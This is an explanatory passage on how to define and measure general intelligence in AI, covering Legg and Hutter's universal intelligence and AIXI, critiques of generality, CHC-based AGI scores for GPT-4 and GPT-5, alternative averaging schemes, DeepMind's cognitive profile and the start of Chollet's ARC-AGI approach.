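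Legg and Hutter's example of a specialist is the chess computer Deep Blue. It scores very low, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can do nothing else. They argued that a very basic learner would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments. This learner keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action. 90% of the time it picks the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random.

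More memory and planning raise the score further. In one environment, the agent earns a reward only if it does the opposite of its last action, so it has to remember what that was. In another, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward, or climb for no reward and then earn much more on the way down, so an agent that looks only one step ahead never chooses to climb.

*Universal Intelligence* gives simple environments more weight in order to reward agents that use Occam's razor well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this use of the razor. The objection is a good one, because a preference for simple explanations may help an agent learn, but that doesn't necessarily make success in simple environments more important. Treating cancer, for example, would add almost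 nothing to an agent's score because it is complex.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The agent that maximises *Υ* is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. It starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and treats every computable environment as a possibility, with simpler ones more likely. It then works as follows:

1. It discards or downgrades the environments that fit its experience badly.
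2. For each remaining one, it works out what every possible course of action would lead to.
3. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over the environments by their probability.

If the three environments in the table were the only ones, AIXI would start with a probability of 89% for the button game, 11% for the card game and 0.3% for the maze. If its first observation ruled out the button game, the probability of the card game would rise to 97%.

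No computer can run AIXI. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so finding it means ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs may run for a very long time, and Turing's work implies that no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. Even if someone supplied the complexities, there would be far too many possible futures to check.

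High scores are still possible for ordinary computers. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any margin, however small, some computable agent scores within that margin of AIXI. Their proof uses a table of AIXI's moves that covers enough turns for the remaining rewards to hardly matter. The table exists, but nobody has a way to work out its contents.

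AIXI would also be a poor choice for many jobs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driverless car would drive better because its designers gave it a lot of knowledge about driving, but it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

### Computable versions and tests

Hutter described a computable relative of AIXI that considers only programs up to a fixed length *l* and gives each a time limit *t*. Each decision takes roughly *t* × 2ˡ steps, far too many to run even for programs of 100 bits. Joel Veness and colleagues built a practical version in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2011), which uses a restricted family of prediction models and samples possible futures instead of checking them all. The same program learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a partly hidden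 version of Pac-Man without knowing the rules, though these are all small problems.

Testing agents raises the same difficulty. Legg and Veness (2011) avoided it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* by generating random programs in a very simple programming language and using them as environments. Random generation produces any particular short program more often than any particular long one, so simple environments automatically get more weight.

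José Hernández-Orallo had already built a related test for people, the C-Test, in which subjects find the missing item in sequences of known complexity. An easy sequence is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the answer is g because the sequence alternates between a forward series and a backward one. The test replaces Kolmogorov complexity with a measure by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. This makes complexity computable, because a program that runs for too long can no longer be the simplest. Legg and Hutter praised the C-Test but objected that subjects only have to spot patterns and never have to act.

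In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test in which the subject takes actions. They called it an anytime intelligence test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still get a score. The score becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test starts with simple environments and short time limits, and makes both more demanding while the subject does well. An agent that acts at random should score zero on average, and no early mistake can make later rewards impossible. In principle, the same test could therefore measure a child, an animal or a program, whether fast or slow.

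In a first trial, reported in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave a simplified test based on Legg and Hutter's definition to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm. The algorithm did about as well as the people. Legg and Hutter had suspected that something like this might happen, because much of the human brain specialises in processing input from the human senses. The trial was small and the test simplified, so the result doesn't refute the definition. But Q-learning can't hold a conversation or plan a holiday, so its score suggests that randomly generated environments leave out most of what people mean by general intelligence.

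### The reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Mathematicians usually ignore this because any universal machine can imitate another using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But each bit of difference doubles or halves a weight, so 10 bits can change it by a factor of 1,024. If the button game had a complexity of 5 bits on another machine and the card game had 2, the specialist's score in the table would drop from 0.25 to 0.03, while the generalist's would stay at 0.14.

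Leike and Hutter showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They described an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and another brings nothing forever. A reference machine can assign this environment 99.9% of the weight and share the remaining 0.1% among all the others. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action, and its other abilities barely affect the score. With the right machine, any computable agent can score almost the maximum, even one that never does anything. AIXI built for one machine can score almost zero when measured with another.

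A bad reference machine can also stop AIXI from learning. For example, AIXI might start out assigning a probability close to 1 to the possibility that any departure from a particular routine will end all rewards forever. As long as the routine gives reasonably high rewards, AIXI never departs from it and so never gets evidence that this is wrong. In a game of predicting zeros and ones, it could stick to a routine that is right a third of the time, even though tossing a coin would be right half the time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration reduces this problem. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks a possible environment at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were the real one.

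Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. They may be right, since Leike and Hutter call their own rigged machines unnatural. But nobody has a good definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily universal machines imitate each other, and proved that his method cannot produce one. So someone still has to choose the weights, which the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

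### The claim that nothing is general

Other critics say that no system can be general at all. Their main mathematical support is the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which every method does equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. David Wolpert and William Macready proved it for optimisation in 1997, and Wolpert had earlier proved a version for learning.

For example, suppose a program has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and must predict the next one, which is either 0 or 1. If every sequence is equally likely, predicting another 1 is right half the time, and so is predicting a 0. The program can do better than chance only if some sequences are more likely than others and its assumptions fit those sequences.

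Some critics have used the theorem against Legg and Hutter's definition, but it doesn't apply there, because their formula doesn't weight all environments equally. An agent that expects simple patterns does well under their weights and could do badly under others.

Yann LeCun, the critic of language models, told a Paris audience that "AGI" was a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He went further on a podcast in December 2025, saying that people only seem general to themselves, as The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't remember enough possible lines of play.

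Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so a system with their design could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

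Neither argument is as strong as it sounds. A laptop running Stockfish is also approximately a Turing machine, but it can't learn to cook from a recipe. LeCun's chess example is about performance, not breadth. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, loses to Stockfish, but he can learn to drive and read a contract.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, developed LeCun's view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They answer Hassabis that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The fraction is indeed tiny. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for assigning a yes or no to every combination of just ten yes-or-no facts, a number with 309 digits. However, nearly all of these rules have no pattern, and nobody needs to learn them.

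### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a useful goal for AI must be feasible, consistent and measurable, and that each well-known definition of AGI fails to meet at least one of these criteria. They call definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because these treat humans, who are specialised, as general. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible, because a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each.

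That objection is based on a misreading of the formula, which gives every agent a score and doesn't require any agent to succeed everywhere. The energy argument also depends on the assumption that a system has to learn each task separately, although skills such as reading help with many tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues add that the formula favours ability over adaptability, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment can only earn rewards by learning, and it earns more if it learns quickly. Their stronger point is that nobody has turned the definition into an effective test.

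Their replacement is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. This is close to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning, except that they refuse to call it general or to use people as the standard.

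They recommend specialised systems, and write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks require conflicting changes to its weights. AlphaFold succeeded by concentrating on proteins. They note that some large models send each query to a specialised part of the network, and count this as evidence for specialisation. But a model that can handle both a contract and a physics problem is a general system, however it is organised inside.

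The evidence from current systems is mixed. Stockfish still beats every language model at chess, as their argument predicts. But Fable 5.2, a general-purpose model, beat most purpose-built systems at robot control. A specialist may usually be best at a well-defined task, while a general system is more useful when nobody knows what the next task will be.

The proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues also has the problem of weights, because someone has to choose what a system will learn before measuring how fast it learns. They exclude useless tasks but don't define "useful", suggesting that economic value or social agreement might settle it. Their goal is at least as ambitious as AGI, since a system that learned to beat people at everything they can do would satisfy most definitions of AGI and go beyond many.

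A comment on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as accepting that machines will eventually surpass people "in all domains where humans are intelligent". His dispute with Hassabis is therefore partly about the word "general", and it gives no reason to think that ordinary computers can't reach human level.

### General over which tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until someone states the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. The proof considers a system that is good at one task and bad at another. It passes if all the weight is on the task it does well and fails if all the weight is on the other.

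Majumdar also argues that a small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status. Suppose it must pass 95% of tasks, and it passes everything in the original mix. If 6% of the new mix is a task it can't do, it passes only 94% and no longer qualifies. Majumdar describes the necessary change as arbitrarily small, but the proof requires a change larger than the permitted failure rate, which is 5% in this example. A related theorem about robustness has a similar fault, because its proof works only if the standard allows no failures.

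Majumdar also shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether it is AGI. People can still test a particular agent. Once the mix of tasks is fixed, a random sample of 1,000 tasks will usually estimate the agent's pass rate to within about three percentage points.

The best reply to all these critics is to accept that generality is relative to a set of tasks, and to use the tasks that arise in this world. These tasks share much of their structure. Objects fall, people have motives, and arithmetic works the same way in a shop and a laboratory. A system can therefore improve at many of them at once, and the losses that the no-free-lunch theorem requires can fall on patternless problems that don't arise in practice. People are better than chimpanzees at chess, law, medicine and cooking, and didn't have to give up one of these to gain another.

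Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give this idea a simple form. They first define a model's generality as its average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, without assuming that the list of tasks is permanent or that one hidden quality called intelligence explains the results. They point out that two models may both average 50% even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails easy ones. They therefore also measure how performance changes with difficulty, and count a model as more general if it succeeds consistently up to some level of difficulty and then declines.

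This would show the uneven abilities of current models more clearly than an average does, but it needs a scale of difficulty, and human experience is an unreliable guide to that scale. According to The Decoder, LeCun observed in his podcast interview that computers could do calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do things that any cat can.

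## Scoring machines on human cognitive abilities

Any measure of generality needs a list of tasks, and psychologists already have one for people. For more than a century, they have mapped human mental abilities by giving the same people many different tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues used this map to give AI systems a percentage score for how close they are to AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proposed a similar scheme that gives ten separate scores and no total.

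### How test scores reveal abilities

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the research that followed. Spearman's explanation was a single general factor, *g*, that contributes to every score:

score on test *j* = *λ*ⱼ × *g* + a part specific to test *j*

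The loading *λ*ⱼ is a number that shows how strongly the test depends on *g*. A correlation *r* measures how closely two sets of scores go together, from −1 to 1. If the specific parts have nothing to do with each other, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

*r*ⱼₖ = *λ*ⱼ × *λ*ₖ

This equation gives the loadings even though nobody can observe *g*. Suppose vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and shape puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic and shape puzzles at 0.42. The square of the vocabulary loading is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for shape puzzles. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that *g* accounts for, which averages about 50% here. In real sets of human tests, a closely related calculation usually gives 40–60%.

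One factor rarely explains all the correlations between tests. Suppose a test of general knowledge has a loading of 0.7 on *g*, which predicts a correlation of 0.56 with vocabulary. If the actual correlation is 0.70, the two tests must share something besides *g*. If other tests of learned material share it too, but shape puzzles don't, a psychologist would add a second factor for learned knowledge. Factor analysis does this with dozens of tests at once to find a few factors that reproduce all the correlations reasonably well.

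Raymond Cattell used this kind of evidence to separate crystallised knowledge, which people have learned, from fluid reasoning, which they use on unfamiliar problems. His former student John Horn added further abilities, such as visual processing. In 1993 John Carroll published a survey of several hundred earlier data sets and arranged the results in three levels. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model combines their work, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and dozens of narrow ones, such as remembering pairs of items, at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

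The CHC model describes how people differ, but researchers still dispute why scores on different tests correlate. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that every test draws on many small mental processes, and that scores correlate because the tests share some of them. Others think abilities help each other develop, as when reading improves vocabulary. If either explanation is right, *g* is a useful summary of the scores, like an average, rather than a single thing in the brain.

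### A percentage for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities from the CHC model and gave each a weight of 10%, so a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. They left out physical skills and specialist professional knowledge. They published scores for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

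| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Find the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities when only some have direct flights | 0% | 7% |
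| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person you met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern cannot fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
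| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing.

Each ability has several parts with their own pass marks. For example, induction, which means working out a rule from examples, is worth 4 of the 10 points for reasoning. The test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which each puzzle is a grid of shapes with one missing. The system gets the puzzles once as pictures and once as descriptions in words. On each version, it earns 2 points if it reaches the 90th percentile of people, 1 point if it falls between the 50th and the 90th, and nothing below that. GPT-5 earned 2 of the 4 points.

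Khoja and Hiscott (2025) suggest in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that such results have more to do with vision than with reasoning. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition. The best models at the time scored 15 to 40 points higher when these puzzles were presented in words instead of pictures, and they beat most people on the version in words. An engineer also found that models did much worse on another set of visual puzzles when he enlarged the grids without changing the logic. If this is right, GPT-5 lost points for reasoning and working memory, as well as for visual processing, because of poor vision, so the ten scores are less independent than they appear in the table.

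The definition is a list of task descriptions with examples, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand and use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to raise their scores by training on the test questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise graders to reword questions for the same reason. But two graders may give different scores, particularly for tasks such as writing a clear paragraph or speaking in a natural voice.

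"Well-educated adult" is also a more demanding standard than it sounds. A score of 100% requires mastering everything on the list, including multivariable calculus in mathematics and judgements about rhythm and pitch in hearing. Many well-educated adults would lose points on both. Without scores from a sample of adults, nobody can tell whether a typical well-educated adult would get 95% or 75%, so GPT-5's 57% is hard to interpret.

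### The zero for long-term memory

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. In one test, the examiner shows the system several faces with names, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks it to name the faces. In another, a user teaches it a procedure for cleaning up a certain kind of data and, after a week's worth of experiences, asks it to clean up a new data set of that kind. The examiner must switch off external tools such as internet search and start a new session before asking. GPT-5's weights didn't change after training, so a new session began with nothing from the old one.

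*A Definition of AGI* calls the usual ways around such gaps "capability contortions", because they use a strong ability to cover for a weak one. One is to put everything relevant, such as all the code for a large program, into a very long context window. This uses working memory in place of long-term memory, but it is expensive and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, breaks down on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Another is to let the model search the internet or a database, which hides how often it makes things up when it answers from memory. Search also doesn't give it a growing record of its own experience. The paper suggests that a better solution might be an extra module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it works.

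The case of Henry Molaison supports their view that this gap matters. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test and could hold a conversation, but he needed care for the rest of his life. An average over many abilities would have made him look far more capable of living independently than he was.

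It is less clear whether notes should count as memory. People also write things down, and newer models such as GPT-6 Astra can keep notes. Under a strict reading of the rule about tools, these notes are an outside aid, so the system still scores zero. But an employer who wants the accounts done in last week's format cares only whether the system follows it. The strict test better measures what the model itself can learn, while a test that allows notes is closer to how people will use the model.

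### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later models would almost certainly do better than GPT-5's 57%, since they are much better at reasoning and working with images, but an exact figure would be a guess.

Other measures can't fill this gap. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025 scores 155, and Claude Fable 5 from June 2026 scores 162. The scores have risen steadily, but a single number can't show which of the ten abilities improved. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests of general intelligence and found that nobody had directly tested the model on some of the abilities researchers have proposed.

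Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of GPT-5's gaps, except in long-term memory, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and later wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

### Averages that penalise gaps

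As percentages of full marks, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30, which average 57. In an ordinary average, high scores offset low ones. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different kind of average. The argument is that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, because abilities depend on each other and the weakest can limit the rest. The formula is the power mean:

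*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores and *p* sets how far a high score can make up for a low one. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. At *p* = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean. For example, scores of 100 and 25 have an ordinary average of 62.5, a geometric mean of 50 and a harmonic mean of 40.

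The formula doesn't determine which *p* is right, so Fourati plots the result for every *p* from −1 to 1 and uses the curve's average height, labelled the "area under the curve" in the paper. The calculation uses a version of GPT-5's scores with working memory at 50 instead of 40, so the ordinary average is 58. Fourati also considers an imaginary successor with a memory score of 30 instead of 0 and all other scores unchanged. The last column gives the successor's results.

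| Type of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (*p* = 1) | 27 | 58 | 61 |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16 | 50 | 58 |
| Geometric (*p* = 0) | 0 | 16 | 55 |
| Harmonic (*p* = −1) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Area under the curve | 7 | 24 | 55 |

Fourati concludes that the ordinary average greatly overstates how close GPT-5 came to general intelligence. However, the 16 in the table has little to do with GPT-5. Any product that includes a zero is zero, so its true geometric mean is zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with a small number, *ε*, before calculating. The other nine scores contribute a fixed amount, so on a scale where full marks are 1, the result depends on *ε* like this:

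geometric mean ≈ 62.5% × *ε*^(1/10)

Fourati's *ε* is one in a million. Its tenth root is about 0.25, which gives a score of 16%. An *ε* of one in a trillion would give about 4%, and one in a hundred would give 39%. The choice is arbitrary, because no memory test could measure the difference between a millionth and a trillionth of human ability. The result also depends on the scale used for the scores. The paper's main formula uses scores from 0 to 100, and an *ε* of a millionth of a point on that scale would give 10%.

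The area under the curve is less sensitive to very small values of *ε*. It falls only from 24 to about 22 as *ε* shrinks towards zero, because most of the area comes from positive values of *p*. But it rises to about 36 if *ε* is one in a hundred. The imaginary successor's geometric mean is 39 points higher than GPT-5's, while its ordinary average is only 3 points higher. Nearly all of the increase in the geometric mean comes from no longer having a zero to replace.

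Fourati supports the lower figures by comparing them with scores on hard reasoning tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10% and 18% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, results closer to the model's area of 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because a test's designers decide how hard it is, and an easier set of puzzles would have produced scores closer to 58.

Treating every ability as essential also causes problems. A deaf person who scored 0 for auditory processing and 100 for everything else would have an ordinary average of 90 and, with Fourati's *ε*, a geometric mean of 25. Nobody would conclude from the lower score that this person lacked general intelligence. Other gaps are disabling, as Molaison's case shows. The choice between averages therefore depends on what each gap prevents a system from doing in practice, which a formula can't determine.

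The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give GPT-5 a score of 70% for reasoning, even though one part of that score, working out a hidden rule that changes without warning, is zero. Fourati instead takes a geometric mean of the parts, weighted by importance, which lowers the reasoning score to 19% and the hearing score from 60% to about 1%. Almost anyone has some narrow ability close to zero, so with enough subdivisions this method would give nearly everyone a very low score.

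### Google DeepMind's profile

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues, including several of the researchers who developed the Levels of AGI grid, published a framework that gives no total score and so doesn't require choosing an average. It covers ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition means knowing about one's own thinking, such as how likely one is to be right. Executive functions include planning and resisting a habitual response. The other two faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once.

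The list draws on brain imaging, studies of patients and laboratory experiments as well as correlations between test scores. Unlike the CHC-based list, it doesn't treat mathematics as a separate faculty, it counts factual knowledge as part of memory, and it lists learning and social cognition separately. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed separately on every task. Leaving it out is an improvement, since the CHC-based list gives points for drawing circles quickly with a mouse, which has more to do with a system's interface than with its intelligence.

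A system would get its profile in three steps:

1. **Test the system.** It does a wide range of tasks for each faculty, in different formats and at different levels of difficulty. The questions stay private so that no model can train on them, and an independent group checks the tasks and the results.
2. **Test people.** A large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools.
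3. **Compare.** For each faculty, the system's score is the percentage of people it beats.

The second step fixes the main weakness of *A Definition of AGI*, which is that a score of 100% doesn't correspond to any measured group of people. Burnell and colleagues also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and to judge memory by how well the system keeps track of information, whatever method it uses. A model that keeps good notes could therefore do well on their memory tests and still get a zero for memory from Hendrycks and colleagues.

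Burnell and colleagues say a system that scored below the median person on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations. They say a system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample at everything tested, but they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

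Scoring above the median on all ten faculties is much harder than being above average overall. Most people would fail, and anyone who passed would be unusually well-rounded. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, one in eleven would. A system could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a better profile than nearly everyone in the sample. This isn't a reason to reject the standard, because AGI is supposed to cover everything, whereas an employer can choose an accountant for accounting skill alone.

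So far the profiles are only illustrations for imaginary systems. Good tests already exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, though many use public questions. To fill the largest gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data science contests. From 17 March to 16 April 2026, entrants could design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition and try them on leading models. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the best four overall. Google planned to announce the results on 1 June. The competition asked for tests, so even excellent entries would complete only part of the first step, and someone would still have to give the tests to a large sample of adults.

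### Whether human abilities fit machines

From a vocabulary test that takes a few minutes and covers a few dozen words, psychologists can infer a lot about a person's general knowledge and something about their reasoning, because these abilities are correlated in the human population. Scores for *g* also help predict job performance and success in education. If abilities are correlated differently in machines, a test that works well for people may measure very little in a machine beyond its performance on that test.

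*A Definition of AGI* notes that people's scores on reasoning puzzles predict their scores on many other tests, but that this may not hold for AI, and gives this as a reason for weighting all ten abilities equally. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition won't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities people lack. They also write that researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

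Researchers can look for a general factor in AI models by treating each model as a test subject and each benchmark as a test. They have found a strong one. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Krakauer found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Both figures are well above the 40–60% typical of people.

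The factor shows only that a model that beats other models on one benchmark usually beats them on the rest, not that models have more general intelligence than people do. Krakauer gives several reasons for this pattern that don't apply to people. Each new model is an attempt to improve on the last, so recent models do better than old ones at everything. A similar analysis of cars from 1920 to 2020 would find a strong general factor linking speed, safety and comfort, although nothing inside a car corresponds to it. Models also learn from much of the same text, and companies train them with the well-known benchmarks in mind.

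The general factor may already be weakening. Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length. This training helped more with difficult mathematics than with recalling facts, which could explain the change. But the later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence at most.

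The CHC model has a general factor at the top and broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, at the middle level. The lists of ten abilities depend more on the middle level. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac looked for these broad abilities in language models in 2024. They expected separate factors for fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge, but found a general factor and another that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge. That combination makes sense for systems that learn most of what they know by reading.

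Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, tested the middle level more directly. They gave text versions of 13 psychological tests to 54 language models and compared the results with data from people. They had sorted the tests in advance into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (memory for events), social reasoning and metacognition. If these groups describe real abilities in models, a model's scores on some tests in a group should help predict its score on another test in that group, even after accounting for its overall performance. The groups had no reliable advantage in predicting scores over random groups of the same sizes.

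These models were much weaker than the best models of 2026. The largest had 141 billion weights, and all but three answered without reasoning first. A better model might have more distinct abilities, or the text versions of the tests might have lost whatever made the tests in each group similar. The result still directly challenges the assumption that machine abilities fall into the human categories, and nobody has shown that this assumption holds for stronger models.

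Their results also show that the same test can measure different things in people and machines. In a digit span test, a person hears a list of digits and repeats it from memory. The language models could see the digits the whole time, so the task tested copying more than memory. They repeated 75% of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 33% for people. But they correctly reversed only 61% of three-digit lists, compared with 96% for people, so a difference in working memory capacity alone can't explain both results.

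The Stroop test is another example. A person sees the name of a colour in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in blue, and has to name the ink. When the word and the ink conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. The accuracy of the models, which got the ink colour as a written label, fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. Hou and colleagues found that models gave the distracting word as their answer 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people, so the shared drop in accuracy doesn't show that models get distracted just as people do.

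Language and reasoning may be less separate in language models than in people. People who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no such clean separation between the two.

Lists of human abilities are still useful for testing machines, because they don't have to describe how a machine works. If AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks, a system has to remember new faces and follow a conversation, whether or not these draw on separate abilities inside it. But the evidence does undermine using one short test to measure a whole ability. A model that solves Raven's puzzles may not be able to find the fault in an unfamiliar machine, so a tester who wants to know whether it can has to test that too. Burnell and colleagues sensibly require several tasks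 in different formats for every faculty.

Comparing models only with each other would also miss some of their most important weaknesses. Factor analysis depends on differences between subjects, so if every model scores zero on remembering a new face two days later, that test has no effect on the results. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both had this gap, which shows up only because the tests were based on a list of human abilities.

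## The ARC-AGI tests of learning in unfamiliar tasks

A machine can do well on a test of human abilities because it has practised on thousands of similar questions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a test of general intelligence should instead measure how efficiently a system learns skills that nobody prepared it for. He also published a set of puzzles for this purpose, which grew into a series of three tests called ARC-AGI. AI systems had beaten all three by late 2026.

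### Buying skill

Chollet pointed out that engineers can make a system skilled at almost any single task by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did with chess, or by supplying more training data. His extreme example is a lookup table that stores a huge number of situations with a good action for each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats that action. With enough entries, such a table could play any video game well, but adding entries would never make it better at learning a different game.

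OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2, had a similar weakness. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found, within days, ways to beat it reliably.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that also work on other tasks.

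Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across a range of tasks. His full formula has more terms, but the main idea is

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it starts learning a task, and experience is the information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has practised. Suppose two programs learn the same card game equally well, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 190, the totals are 20 and 200, so the first program is ten times as intelligent by this measure.

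Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because it depends on the length of the shortest possible programs, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. But Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards an agent earns, while Chollet's gives less credit for success that comes from the agent's prior knowledge.

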